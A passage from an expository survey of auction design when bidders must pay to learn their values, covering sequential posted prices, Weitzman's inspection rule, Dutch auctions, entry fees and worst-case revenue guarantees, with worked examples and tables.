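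The proof uses bidders with unequal costs. Suppose Ann can learn her value almost for free, while Ben must pay 3 to learn his own value and 1 to learn Ann's. Each value is high or low with equal probability, and the item is worth nothing to a bidder who hasn't worked out how to use it. Ben wins only if his value is high and Ann's is low, which happens a quarter of the time, and winning earns him 16 before investigation costs. If he investigates his own value first, his expected profit is 4 − 3 = 1. He does better to investigate Ann's value first and his own only if hers is low, because his costs then average 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and his expected profit is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5.

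An auction in stages could spare Ben the need to investigate by revealing whether Ann's value is high. But Ann would then pretend her value was high even when it was low. Ben would give up without investigating, and Ann would win at the lowest price instead of risking defeat. The seller therefore has to accept either spying or deception.

Larson and Sandholm's earlier paper, *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions*, found that bidders may use computation to work out their rivals' values not only in sealed-bid auctions but also in ascending ones, where the bidding reveals some of this information anyway. However, the impossibility proof assumes that Ben can investigate Ann. *Dominant-Strategy Auction Design for Agents with Uncertain, Private Values* (Thompson and Leyton-Brown, 2011) points out that this leaves open what a seller can do when bidders can investigate only themselves.

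### Sequential posted prices

Thompson and Leyton-Brown look for auctions with dominant strategies because bidders then don't have to coordinate, know much about each other or trust their rivals to be rational. Designers have more freedom if they rely on equilibrium instead, as Ozbek does with the two-stage auction in *Optimal Auction Design under Costly Learning* (2025).

Thompson and Leyton-Brown first restore a version of the revelation principle. In what they call a dynamically direct mechanism, the seller repeatedly asks a bidder to carry out a particular inspection and report the result. Any auction with dominant strategies has an equivalent of this kind in which obeying and reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy. To see why, imagine that each bidder hires an agent who plays the bidder's best strategy from the original auction and asks the bidder for information only when that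 strategy requires it. Lying to the agent is the same as playing a worse strategy in the original auction. In the example with two offers at 1/2, the seller would ask Ann for her value, then ask Ben for his only if hers was below 1/2.

A seller could hardly run a dynamically direct mechanism, because the seller would have to know how every bidder investigates and at what cost. Such mechanisms are useful in proofs, since if none of them can achieve an outcome, no auction with dominant strategies can either.

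With sequential posted prices, the seller makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer to each bidder in turn until the item is sold. The main theorem is that this always gives bidders dominant strategies, and that in some settings no other mechanism does. The first part holds because Ben, when he gets an offer, faces the same decision as a lone buyer. Values are independent, so he learns nothing about his own from Ann's refusal, and he doesn't care who gets the item if he refuses it.

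The negative half considers bidders who each have either a high or a low value and can pay to learn which. The seller uses no randomness, and losers pay nothing. The proof has five steps.

1. The seller can base the outcome only on the values of bidders who inspect, because nobody knows the other values.
2. A bidder will inspect only if the result decides whether they win. If they would win or lose either way, they would skip the inspection and save the cost. If they won only with a low value, they would have a reason to lie.
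3. Suppose everyone's value is high. Either nobody inspects, and the seller has fixed the outcome in advance, or someone does, say Ann. Ann must win, because her value is high. There is only one item, so nobody else can be inspecting, as they would have to win too. The outcome therefore doesn't depend on the others' values, and Ann wins whenever hers is high.
4. Now suppose Ann's value is low and everyone else's is high. By the same reasoning, either no further bidder inspects or there is a next bidder, say Ben, who wins whenever his value is high and Ann's is low. Repeating the argument puts all the bidders who might inspect in a queue.
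5. The price Ann pays can't depend on the other bidders' values, because the seller never learns them when she wins. Ben's price can't vary either, because he gets his turn only after Ann has reported a low value. So each bidder in the queue faces a fixed price, just as with sequential posted prices.

A second-price auction fails at the third step. When all values are high, it requires several bidders to have inspected, although at most one of them can gain from inspecting.

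Celis and colleagues extend the theorem from two possible values to any prior with a finite average, with the inspection thresholds replacing the high and low values. If the seller wants Ann to inspect, the price she faces must lie between her thresholds, so she must win if her value is above the upper one. The seller therefore can't ask anyone to inspect after her, since both might have values above their upper thresholds and they can't both win. In a truthful mechanism, Ann also can't pay one price when her value is very high and another when it is moderate, because she would always report whichever value gave her the lower price.

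For a single item, the theorem covers every deterministic auction with dominant strategies. When the seller can serve several bidders, it covers only revenue-maximising auctions in which everyone observes the seller's dealings with everyone else. If those dealings are private and the seller has two or more units, some other mechanisms earn more than the best sequential posted prices.

### A limit on revenue

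Celis and colleagues also use clipped values to find an upper bound on what a seller can earn from several bidders. As in the single-buyer case, they move any value outside the inspection thresholds to the nearer threshold. They then replace each bidder with an informed one who knows their clipped value. The best classical auction for these informed bidders earns at least as much as any deterministic dominant-strategy auction for the real ones.

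The proof takes any such auction for the real bidders and adapts it to the informed ones. The seller replaces a report of the lower threshold with a random value below it, and a report of the upper threshold with a random value above it, both drawn from the prior, and then runs the original auction. A bidder whom the original auction asks to inspect always faces a price between the thresholds, so the replacement never changes whether they want to buy. A bidder who buys without inspecting pays at most the lower threshold, which every informed bidder is willing to pay. Informed bidders therefore have no reason to lie, and the seller earns the same revenue as in the original auction.

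A real bidder and their informed replacement respond identically to a posted price, so results about posted prices for informed bidders carry over. Celis and colleagues apply a 2010 theorem by Chawla and others, which guarantees that some sequence of posted prices earns at least (e − 1)/e of the limit, about 63 percent, when the seller has one item or several identical ones. The guarantee is one half when the constraint on which bidders the seller can serve together is a matroid, meaning that a smaller feasible group can always add someone from a larger one and remain feasible. It is one third when two such constraints apply at once.

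Sellers can do much better than these guarantees in particular cases. Take Ann and Ben again, with an inspection cost of 0.08 and thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6. The seller offers Ann the item for just under 0.6. She inspects and buys with probability 0.4. If she refuses, the seller offers it to Ben for just under 0.4, and he buys it unseen. Expected revenue is

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48.

No deterministic auction with dominant strategies can earn more than this. An informed bidder's clipped value is 0.6 with probability 0.4, 0.4 with probability 0.4, and otherwise something in between. After ironing, the virtual value is 0.6 for a bidder whose clipped value is 0.6 and 4/15 for any other bidder. With probability 0.64, at least one of the two bidders has a clipped value of 0.6, so the best classical auction earns 0.64 × 0.6 + 0.36 × 4/15 = 0.48.

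The classical benchmark for two bidders is 5/12, or about 0.417. The seller does better here because Ben doesn't know his value. A seller facing an informed Ben alone could expect at most 1/4, but an uninformed Ben always pays 0.4. Ben's expected surplus is 0.06, and Ann's is close to zero because the price of 0.6 leaves her just enough to cover the inspection.

The next table gives the best sequential posted prices for several costs of learning one's value. Celis and colleagues work out the case where the cost is 0.01, and the same method gives the others.

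| Inspection cost | Offer to Ann | Offer to Ben | Revenue | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.391 | 0.416 |
| 0.045 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.423 | 0.434 |
| 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| 0.125 | 0.50 | None needed | 0.500 | 0.500 |

If inspection were free, the seller could earn the classical 0.417 from a second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2. With any positive inspection cost, bidders no longer have a dominant strategy in that auction. The best posted prices earn 0.391 even when inspection is almost free, so insisting on dominant strategies costs the seller about 6 percent of revenue.

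### How much depends on the assumptions

That 6 percent loss depends on the seller not randomising. Suppose inspection costs 0.01 and Ann and Ben submit sealed bids. With probability 0.84, the seller then runs a second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2. Otherwise it offers the item for 1/2 to the two bidders in random order, treating a bid above 1/2 as acceptance. Ann therefore has at least an 8 percent chance of facing a price of 1/2 that Ben can't influence. Knowing her value is worth 1/8 to her in that case and never hurts her in the others, so inspecting is worth at least 0.01 whatever Ben does. Inspecting and bidding truthfully is now a dominant strategy, and the seller earns 0.41 instead of 0.391. Celis and colleagues say that randomised mechanisms can beat the best sequential posted prices and that their revenue limit doesn't cover such mechanisms. This example works only when the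 inspection cost is small. At 0.08, even a seller who always made offers in random order couldn't guarantee that inspecting was worthwhile whatever the rival did.

A second assumption is that everyone knows the inspection costs. Bidders in a sequence of posted prices don't need to know their rivals' costs, but the seller needs good estimates to set the prices. Suppose the seller expects a cost of 0.08 and offers the item first for just under 0.6 and then for just under 0.4. If the true cost is 0.09, Ann walks away without inspecting, and revenue falls to 0.40. If it is 0.07, Ben inspects instead of buying unseen, and revenue falls to about 0.38. Both revenues are below the classical benchmark. A more cautious seller could charge 0.57 and 0.37, which earns 0.456 at all three costs.

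The bidders must know their own costs and be able to plan around them without incurring more. Halpern and Pass make the same assumption in their games and defend it for experienced players, but it is harder to defend for someone buying a house or a company for the first time.

*Auction Design with Private Priors and Costly Learning* (2026) drops the assumption that the seller knows the priors and lets each bidder have private information about the distribution of their own value. The seller asks bidders for this information and then assigns each of them an investigation, much as the seller of a company controls who sees its confidential records. The seller has to discourage bidders from misstating their priors as well as their costs, which adds constraints to the design problem.

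Finally, Thompson and Leyton-Brown assume that bidders can't investigate their rivals. Sequential posted prices seem to need this assumption less than other auctions do. In Larson and Sandholm's example, Ann wins even when both values are low, so she loses nothing by pretending that hers is high. If she had to buy at a posted price above her low value, pretending would lose her money. Ben has no reason to investigate Ann either, because once he gets an offer he knows that the item is still for sale. This reasoning fails if their values are related. Investigating Ann might then be an easy way for Ben to learn about his own value, and her refusal would suggest that the item is worth less to him. Thompson and Leyton-Brown left that case for later work.

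## Which auction leads bidders to investigate efficiently, and which earns most?

Sequential posted prices give every bidder a dominant strategy, but the seller has to fix the prices in advance and can't let bidders compete. Most research on costly learning requires only an equilibrium, in which each bidder's plan is best given the rivals' plans. Many more formats meet this weaker requirement, and they differ in who investigates and when.

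### The best order of inspection

Suppose a planner who cares only about welfare can tell Ann and Ben what to do. Their values are uniform between 0 and 1, and learning either value costs 0.08. If both inspect at once and the higher value wins, welfare is 2/3 − 0.16 ≈ 0.507. The planner can do better by having Ann inspect first, and Ben only if her value is low.

Martin Weitzman solved the general version of this problem in 1979. His rule gives each bidder a strike price σ, defined by

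E[(v − σ)⁺] = c.

A bidder who could certainly buy at σ would find inspecting only just worthwhile, so σ is the upper inspection threshold from earlier. The planner has bidders inspect in descending order of strike price, stops once the best value found is at least as high as every remaining strike price, and gives the item to the bidder with that value. Ann and Ben both have a strike price of 0.6. Ann inspects first and gets the item if her value is at least 0.6. Otherwise Ben inspects too, and the bidder with the higher value gets the item. Inspections now cost 0.128 on average, the winner's value averages 0.656, and welfare is 0.528.

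The best order of inspection depends more on how high a bidder's value might be than on its average. Suppose Ben's value is instead 2 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. His average value is only 0.2, but his strike price is 1.2, so he should inspect first. If his value turns out to be 2, Ann doesn't need to inspect. Welfare is 0.498 if Ben inspects first and 0.490 if Ann does.

Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl (2016), in *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search*, prove that the rule is optimal with an idea from finance. Imagine that a bidder pays for the inspection by selling an investor the right to any value above σ. By the definition of σ, this right is worth exactly c. The bidder then has no inspection cost and a value capped at σ, which is κ = min(v, σ). The deal is fair to the investor only if a bidder who inspects and finds a value above σ always gets the item. Whenever such a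 bidder loses, some of the inspection cost is wasted. Welfare therefore can't exceed the average of the highest κ, and Weitzman's rule reaches that limit. For Ann and Ben the limit is

∫₀^0.6 (1 − x²) dx = 0.528.

### Why the price should fall

In most auctions, a bidder can inspect, find a high value and still lose. Suppose nobody may take the item without inspecting it, as when a company must complete due diligence before an acquisition. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, a bidder who hasn't inspected should bid 0.42, the average value minus the inspection cost. In equilibrium, one of Ann and Ben inspects before bidding, the other bids 0.42 without inspecting, and welfare is 0.508.

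The loss can be far larger. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, each bidder's value is M with probability 1/M and 0 otherwise, and inspecting costs c, which is less than 1. With M = 1,000, c = 0.9 and 10,000 bidders, inspecting one at a time finds a bidder who values the item at 1,000 after about 1,000 inspections, and expected welfare is about 100. If all bidders must decide at the start whether to inspect, the best number of inspections is about 105. That usually finds no bidder with a high value, and expected welfare is only about 5.

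An ascending auction can solve this problem, because bidders can inspect in turn and everyone else can drop out once one of them stays in. Kleinberg and colleagues show that it can also fail. Suppose instead that half the bidders have a modest value L. A bidder who stays in while the price is below L has probably found only L, so the others can't tell whether the search is over. Once the price passes L, anyone who hasn't yet inspected expects to lose money by inspecting.

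In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until someone claims the item. A bidder who inspects the item can claim it immediately at the current price, so bidders know the most they will pay before they inspect. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that any equilibrium of this auction corresponds to an equilibrium among informed bidders whose values are κ, with the same welfare and revenue. If bidders are alike and independent, the symmetric equilibrium is fully efficient. In any other equilibrium, welfare is at least 1 − 1/e of the maximum, or about 63 percent.

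In the example's Dutch auction, Ann and Ben each pick a random price between 0.42 and 0.30 at which to inspect. A bidder who finds a value of 0.6 or more claims the item at once. One who finds a lower value v waits for the price to fall to v/2. The bidder who picked the lower price therefore inspects only if the other's value was below 0.6, which is Weitzman's rule, and welfare is 0.528. A Dutch auction usually has the same outcome as a sealed-bid first-price auction, but here the outcomes differ because bidders in the sealed-bid auction must decide whether to inspect before anyone else has acted.

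### Start-ups and timber

Vickrey criticised the Dutch auction because strong bidders shade their bids more than weak ones, so the item may not go to the bidder who values it most. Kleinberg and colleagues compared this loss with the loss from badly coordinated inspections, using two sets of numbers. They chose the first to resemble sales of start-up companies, with five bidders and inspection costs averaging a third of the value. Press reports put the cost of due diligence at 20 to 40 percent of the deal. The second set comes from James Roberts and Andrew Sweeting's estimates for US timber auctions, with inspection costs of a few percent of the value.

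| Setting | Second-price | Buyers approached in turn | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups, baseline | 3 | – | 0.01 |
| Start-ups, two bidders | 1 | – | 1 |
| Start-ups, ten bidders | 5 | – | 0 |
| Start-ups, 20 bidders and very high costs | 50 | – | 0 |
| Timber, baseline | 2.5 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| Timber, inspection at a third of the value | 17 | 3.8 | 0.02 |

The figures are welfare losses as a percentage of the best possible outcome. In the middle column, the seller approaches buyers one at a time, and each newcomer may try to outbid the current leader.

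The Dutch auction loses very little efficiency in nearly every case. Switching to it usually raises efficiency by only a few percent, but the gain in revenue is larger. In the start-up baseline, the second-price auction's revenue was 40 percent below the first-best benchmark, because its bidders typically made only about half as many inspections as bidders in the Dutch auction.

These comparisons leave out the ascending auction, because Kleinberg and colleagues had no practical way to compute its equilibrium with more than two bidders. The timber results are also biased toward the alternatives to the second-price auction, because bidders there had to inspect before bidding, which lowers the second-price auction's welfare. The start-up numbers are rough choices, but when Kleinberg and colleagues varied them, the second-price auction still lost more in every case except the one with two bidders,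 where the losses were too close to rank.

### When a bidder may buy unseen

The Dutch auction's efficiency also depends on requiring buyers to inspect before buying, but a used-car buyer, for example, can skip the mechanic. If Ann and Ben may buy without inspecting, the best plan is for Ann to inspect first and keep the item if her value is above 0.6. If her value is between 0.4 and 0.6, Ben inspects too, and whoever values the item more gets it. If her value is below 0.4, Ben takes the item without inspecting.

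| Who inspects | Welfare if inspection is required | Welfare if it is optional |
|---|---|---|
| Both, at once | 0.507 | 0.507 |
| One, while the other bids unseen | 0.508 | 0.545 |
| One first, the other only if needed | 0.528 | 0.549 |

Good timing adds 0.020 when inspection is required but only 0.004 when it is optional. In the optional case, a second-price auction already reaches 0.545 if Ann and Ben can settle which of them inspects.

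Ben also can't learn what he needs from a falling price, which is whether Ann's value is below 0.4 or between 0.4 and 0.6. He learns only that it isn't high. Kleinberg and colleagues suspect that the best format would narrow the range of possible prices from both ends. When inspection is optional, they can prove only that the Dutch auction achieves at least about 32 percent of the maximum welfare, half their usual guarantee.

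### Does a bidder gain what society gains from learning?

If bidders must do all their learning before the auction, the second-price auction, which is the VCG mechanism for a single item, gives them the right incentives. Bergemann and Välimäki (2002), in *Information Acquisition and Efficient Mechanism Design*, prove that with private values VCG leads to both efficient learning and an efficient allocation. VCG charges each bidder the loss their presence causes the others, so if a bidder's learning raises total welfare, their own payoff rises by the same amount.

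In the earlier table of Ann's and Ben's payoffs in a second-price auction, Ann's inspection changes welfare and her payoff by the same amount. If neither inspects, welfare is 0.5 and her payoff is 0. If she alone inspects, both rise by 0.045. If Ben is already inspecting, her inspection lowers both by 0.038. The efficient plan, in which only one of them inspects, is therefore an equilibrium. There is also an equilibrium in which both randomise over whether to inspect.

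Bergemann and Välimäki also show that, with common values, no mechanism can in general achieve both kinds of efficiency. Even when an efficient equilibrium exists, an inefficient one may exist too. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example that works with these numbers. A company is worth 100 on average to either Alice or Bob, and nobody may buy it without investigating, which costs Alice 99 and Bob 1. If Bob expects Alice to investigate and bid the true value, he can't profit by competing, so he stays out. Alice then buys the company for nothing and makes 1 on average, so welfare is 1, whereas it would be 99 if Bob alone investigated and bought the company.

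The payment rule can also change bidders' incentives to learn. Mark Stegeman showed in 1996 that first-price and second-price auctions give the same incentives when bidders have independent private values. Persico's *Information Acquisition in Auctions* (2000) finds that a first-price auction gives bidders more reason to learn when values are affiliated, meaning that a high value for one bidder makes high values for the others more likely. A first-price bidder wants to bid only just above the strongest rival, and research into the item's value also helps to predict what rivals will bid. In a second-price auction, the winner's bid doesn't set the price, so predicting rivals' bids accurately matters less.

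The extra learning can make a first-price auction earn more than a second-price one. *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* (Tian, 2026) derives this result for a case in which bidders choose how much to learn. When bidders' information is fixed and values are affiliated, the second-price auction earns at least as much, as Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber showed in 1982.

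### Watching rivals drop out

An ascending auction lets bidders postpone learning their values until they see how much competition remains. *Auctions and Information Acquisition* (Compte and Jehiel, 2005) compares it with a sealed-bid second-price auction when some bidders already know their values and others can pay to learn theirs, though they may also buy without doing so.

In one numerical example, values are uniform between 0 and 1, five bidders are informed, and learning one's value costs 0.025. In the sealed-bid auction, an uninformed bidder who learns their value gains only if that value exceeds all five informed bidders' values. The gain averages 1/42, or about 0.024, which is less than the cost of learning, so no uninformed bidder learns, and each bids the average value, 0.5.

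Suppose the price in the ascending auction is 0.5 and only one informed rival is left. Learning is then worth 0.042 on average, which is more than it costs. The chance that more rivals will drop out gives an uninformed bidder enough reason to stay in above 0.5. This is safe while at least two rivals remain, because the auction can't end before another one leaves. Compte and Jehiel calculate that uninformed bidders will stay until the price reaches about 0.55.

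The seller gains from both effects, because some bidders discover high values they would otherwise have missed, and those who are merely waiting push up the price. Compte and Jehiel put the revenue gain from waiting alone at 2.8 percent or more if there are many uninformed bidders, although their formula gives about 1.6 percent for five informed ones. They prove that the ascending auction earns more whenever there are enough bidders. With few bidders it can earn less, because a bidder who learns that the item is worth little to them drops out early and the winner pays less.

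The advantage disappears if bidders can't see how many rivals remain. With enough bidders, there is then an equilibrium in which nobody investigates, just as with sealed bids. A rising price alone can only discourage a bidder, because it shows that some rival has a high value.

A sale in two rounds can have a similar effect. The seller takes sealed bids, invites the two highest bidders to investigate, and then holds a second-price auction between them with the third-highest first-round bid as the minimum price. Compte and Jehiel suggest that this is why sellers of complex assets often use several rounds.

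### Charging bidders before they learn

In the required-inspection case, the Dutch auction is the most efficient format for Ann and Ben, but it earns 0.312, while the second-price auction in which one of them inspects earns 0.332. A seller who can charge for admission before anyone has learned anything doesn't have to choose between efficiency and revenue. Ann and Ben each expect a surplus of 0.108 from the Dutch auction, so the seller can charge each of them that much to enter, which raises revenue to 0.528, all of the available welfare.

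Jacques Crémer, Yossi Spiegel and Charles Zheng designed a sequential scheme of this kind for a seller who knows each bidder's prior and inspection cost and can make contracts about inspection. As Kleinberg and colleagues describe it, the seller calls on bidders one at a time to inspect and then bid against a reserve equal to the highest remaining strike price. Ann goes first and can buy at 0.6. If she doesn't, Ben inspects and they compete in a second-price auction. The sale earns 0.384 on average and leaves Ann a surplus of 0.036 and Ben 0.108. The seller can collect both surpluses through entry fees, which again brings revenue to 0.528.

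Fees like these work only if bidders commit before they investigate. In *Optimal Auctions with Information Acquisition* (Shi, 2007), bidders see the rules, privately choose how much to learn, and only then decide whether to take part. A bidder who gets bad news can leave without paying the seller, so the seller has to influence learning through the reserve price.

Information is most valuable to a buyer when the price is close to their average value, because it is then most likely to change their decision to buy. This is why the uniform buyer's inspection thresholds meet at 1/2. Shi shows that the same pattern holds whenever a better signal spreads out the buyer's estimates around a fixed point, so that the distributions of estimates under the better and worse signals cross only once.

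Shi shows that, with one buyer whose value is normally distributed, the seller's best price is never above the standard price, which is Myerson's price for a buyer who has the same information without having to acquire it. If the standard price is above the average value, only a buyer with good news will pay it, so the seller lowers the price to encourage learning. If it is below the average, an uninformed buyer would accept it and learning can only lose the sale, so the seller lowers the price to discourage learning. In the earlier example of a buyer whose value was uniformly distributed, a seller who valued the item at 1/2 had to cut the price from 3/4 to keep the buyer inspecting, and a seller with no use for the item charged less than 1/2 to prevent inspection.

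With many bidders, the seller usually wants them to learn their values, because somebody is then likely to discover a high one. The seller should therefore move the reserve towards the average value, which can mean raising it. If values are uniform between 1 and 2 and bidders learn them almost exactly, the standard reserve is about 1, which excludes nobody. Shi's reserve lies between that and the average of 1.5. The higher reserve may leave the item unsold more often, but it gives each bidder more reason to investigate.

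A reserve below the average value also makes bidders learn more than is efficient. Bergemann and Välimäki show that a second-price auction with no reserve already gives bidders the right incentive to learn. Raising the reserve toward the average strengthens that incentive.

Shi's result for many bidders assumes that they all learn the same amount and that there are enough of them for the seller to benefit. A seller might do better by treating identical bidders differently, as the planner does by sending Ann to inspect before Ben.

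### Bidders who know their own prospects

Entry fees can take the whole surplus only if the seller knows what each bidder expects to gain. Ozbek studies bidders who privately know their average value and their cost of learning more. Each bidder registers a plan of investigation and pays a fee, then investigates and bids in a second-price auction without a reserve. Ozbek concludes that this maximises both revenue and welfare, so the seller has no reason to withhold the item or favour weaker bidders, as happens in Myerson's auction.

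The seller can replace any other final-stage rule with a second-price auction and adjust the fee for each plan to offset the change in the bidder's expected payoff. Every bidder then faces the same choices as before, but the item always goes to the bidder who values it most. Total surplus is at least as high, bidders get the same amount, and the seller keeps any increase. Bidders also learn efficiently, because in a second-price auction their gain from learning equals society's.

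Bidders still keep part of the surplus because the fee can't depend on their cost of learning. If it did, they would all claim whichever cost carried the lowest fee. The fee therefore has to be low enough for the bidder with the highest cost to accept, which leaves a surplus for bidders with lower costs. The fee can depend on the average value, because the seller can check that the registered plan is consistent with it. In Ozbek's model, a seller who can't check anything charges one flat fee.

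In *Auction Design with Private Priors and Costly Learning*, published eleven months later, Ozbek finds that allocating the item efficiently can cost the seller money. In the example, two bidders each value the item at 0 or 1. Each is equally likely to be optimistic, with a 40 percent chance of valuing it at 1, or doubtful, with a 20 percent chance. Both take a test that costs them very little and is right six times out of seven. The last column shows the seller's gain from a sale after allowing for the extra surplus it must leave to optimistic bidders so that they don't pose as doubtful.

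| Bidder | Test result | Expected value | Seller's gain from a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Positive | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Doubtful | Positive | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Optimistic | Negative | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Doubtful | Negative | 0.04 | −0.12 |

In the second row, if the seller charges doubtful bidders 0.60 after a positive result, an optimistic bidder who posed as doubtful would pay 0.60 for something worth 0.80. Optimistic bidders also get a positive result more often, three times in seven compared with two in seven for doubtful bidders. The expected gain from posing is 0.20 × 3/7 = 0.086, or 0.30 for each sale to a truly doubtful bidder.

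The last row is negative, so the seller should keep the item when both bidders are doubtful and both tests are negative, even though each bidder still expects it to be worth 0.04. This happens with probability 25/196. Withholding the item in that case raises revenue from at most 73/196 (0.372) to 76/196 (0.388).

The two papers reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about a bidder who lies about their prior. In the 2025 model, the registered plan fixes the distribution of results, whoever carries it out. An optimistic bidder who registers as doubtful therefore faces the same distribution as a doubtful bidder. Their payoff in the auction depends only on the plan, so the seller can adjust the fee to cancel the effect of any change in the final rules. In the 2026 model, the plan specifies only the test. An optimistic bidder who registers as doubtful still has a 40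 percent chance of valuing the item at 1, so they gain more from the final stage than the doubtful bidder they imitate. No single fee can cancel the effect of a change for both bidders, so the seller has to make the doubtful bidder's deal less attractive.

The 2025 paper also assumes that the seller never withholds the item. Dropping that assumption alone wouldn't change its result, because every bidder in its model values the item at more than zero, so an efficient allocation always sells it.

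In the earlier paper, the seller also charges the same fee however much a bidder learns, provided the average value is the same, whereas in the later one the seller can assign tests based on bidders' reported costs. A bidder with a low cost can gain by reporting a high one, so the seller should count each test as costing more than it does. If the cost is uniformly distributed between zero and some maximum, the seller should count it double. In the example, this means testing only one of two optimistic bidders unless both report low costs. The change adds less than 0.0004 to revenue, whereas withholding the item adds 0.015.

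Both papers assume that the seller can control what bidders investigate. The later one also rules out private research, although a bidder for a company could hire its own analysts, and it requires bidders to commit to the final stage before they see their test results. If they could withdraw after bad results, the seller would face further constraints, which Ozbek leaves for future work.

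## What revenue can a seller guarantee without knowing what the bidders know?

Bidders for an oil field or a block of shares have to consider what their rivals know, because the item has a common value and each bidder has only partial evidence of it. Bidders with private values can mostly ignore what their rivals know. The seller of a common-value item may know from past sales what such items tend to be worth, but not what evidence each bidder has. With two bidders and the same prior, a first-price auction can earn anything from a third of the item's expected value to all of it, depending on what the bidders know.

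### The winner's curse

Suppose two companies bid for a patent, and each has privately found one use for it. Both uses will become public after the sale, so the patent's value to the winner is the value of the better use. Call the value of a company's own use its signal, s. The signals are independent, and each is below v with probability √v, for any v between 0 and 1. Both are then below v with probability √v × √v = v, so the patent's value is uniform between 0 and 1.

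A company with a signal of 0.25 has an even chance of holding the better use, and expects the patent to be worth 0.417. Suppose both companies bid their estimates in a second-price auction. This company wins only if the rival's signal is below 0.25, and then the patent is worth exactly 0.25. It pays the rival's estimate, which is never below 1/3, so it loses money every time it wins. This is called the winner's curse, and it arises because winning shows that the rival's evidence was less favourable, which is a reason to lower the estimate. Careful bidders allow for this by bidding less, and in equilibrium each company bids only its signal. The next section covers bidders who don't make this adjustment.

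In 1983 Richard Engelbrecht-Wiggans, Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber analysed a first-price auction in which one bidder knows the item's value exactly and the other knows only the prior. If the value v is uniform on [0, 1], the informed bidder bids v/2 and the uninformed one picks a bid uniformly at random between 0 and 1/2. An uninformed bid of 0.3 wins only when v is below 0.6, so the item is worth 0.3 on average when that bid wins, and the bidder breaks even, as with every other bid in the range. If the informed bidder bids b, it wins with probability 2b and earns 2b(v − b) on average, which is largest at b = v/2.

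| What the two bidders know | First-price revenue | Bidders' joint surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Neither knows anything | 0.500 | 0 |
| Both know the exact value | 0.500 | 0 |
| One knows the exact value, the other nothing | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Each knows one use of the patent | 0.167 | 0.333 |

The seller loses revenue because the bidders have different information, not because they have little. In the patent example, the seller would earn twice as much by posting a price of 1/3 as by holding an auction. Every company would accept that price, since even one with a signal of zero expects the patent to be worth 1/3. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris prove in *Countering the Winners Curse* that this is the best the seller can do if it has to sell. If it may keep the item, it should favour bidders with low signals, for whom winning becomes good news about the item's value.

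A seller who relied on that advice could still earn only 1/9. This could happen if both companies had learned only whether the patent was worth more than 2/3. If it was not, they would expect it to be worth exactly 1/3 and might refuse the price.

### Betting on what rivals know

A seller who knew the bidders' beliefs exactly could often take all the surplus. In Myerson's example of two bidders who each value an item at 10 or 100, the seller collected the item's full expected value by adding a side bet for any bidder who reported a low value. Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, retell Myerson's story of how he found this. In the late 1970s, his university gave him $100 for computer time. In his first two trial runs, the bidders' values were correlated, and the seller earned as much as if it could see them. Private information reduced the seller's revenue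 only in the third run, where the values were independent, and he built his theory on that case.

Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean proved in 1985 and 1988 that such bets work for almost any correlation, however weak, but a weaker correlation requires larger bets. Suppose a bidder with a value of 10 thinks there is a 51 percent chance that the rival's value is also 10, while a bidder with a value of 100 thinks that chance is 49 percent. To stop high bidders from posing as low, the seller must offer low bidders a bet that pays them 540 if the rival reports 10 and costs them 562 if the rival reports 100. The seller then expects to earn 77.

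If the 51 percent is really 52 (and the 49 really 48), a low bidder gains 11 on average from the bet, and revenue falls to about 66. The seller would have earned 74 by setting a minimum price of 100. If the true figure is 50 percent, a low bidder loses 11 on average, more than the item is worth to them, and does not take part.

Brooks and Du point out that exact independence would be a remarkable coincidence. Taken literally, the standard theory therefore implies that sellers should use strange bets in nearly every real sale, and Myerson's simple auction only in the special case of exact independence.

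### Designing for the worst case

In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson urged theorists to make their work more practical by assuming less common knowledge, meaning facts that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. Economists now call this the Wilson doctrine. Under this doctrine, a mechanism shouldn't depend on fine details, such as the 51 percent above, that are common knowledge in the model but not in practice.

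Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris turned this into a research programme in 2005, which they review in *An Introduction to Robust Mechanism Design*. They asked which outcomes a designer can achieve whatever the participants believe about one another. In standard auction settings, these are the outcomes for which each bidder wants to be truthful whatever information the others have, as long as the others are truthful too.

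In 2007, Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely studied a seller who knows the distribution of private values but not what bidders believe about their rivals, and who judges each auction by its revenue under the beliefs that would make it earn least. *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms* (2026) restates their result that, under a regularity condition, no mechanism does better on this test than the best one with dominant strategies. In Myerson's example, the best dominant-strategy auction never sells below 100 and earns 66.7, about 5 percent less than the 70 the seller earns with the side bets.

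When an item has a common value, bidders in an ordinary auction have no dominant strategy, because the right bid depends on what winning would reveal about that value. Researchers therefore compare mechanisms by their guarantee, the lowest expected revenue a mechanism can earn across every pattern of information that fits the prior and every equilibrium the bidders might then play.

### The first-price auction's guarantee

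Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2017), in *First-Price Auctions with General Information Structures*, worked out the revenue a seller can guarantee in a first-price auction without knowing what the bidders know. They use the fact that if winning bids were too low, some bidder would gain by bidding more.

Take two bidders and a common value that is uniform on [0, 1]. Suppose the winning bid is β(v) when the value is v, that it rises with v, and that the bidders win equally often. The general proof shows that other patterns can't give lower winning bids. Now let one bidder raise every bid that would have been below β(w) to β(w). This bidder wins every time the value is below w, instead of half the time, but pays β(w) instead of β(v). The change is unprofitable only if

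∫₀ʷ (v − β(w)) dv ≤ ½ ∫₀ʷ (v − β(v)) dv,

which rearranges to

β(w) ≥ w/4 + (1/(2w)) ∫₀ʷ β(v) dv.

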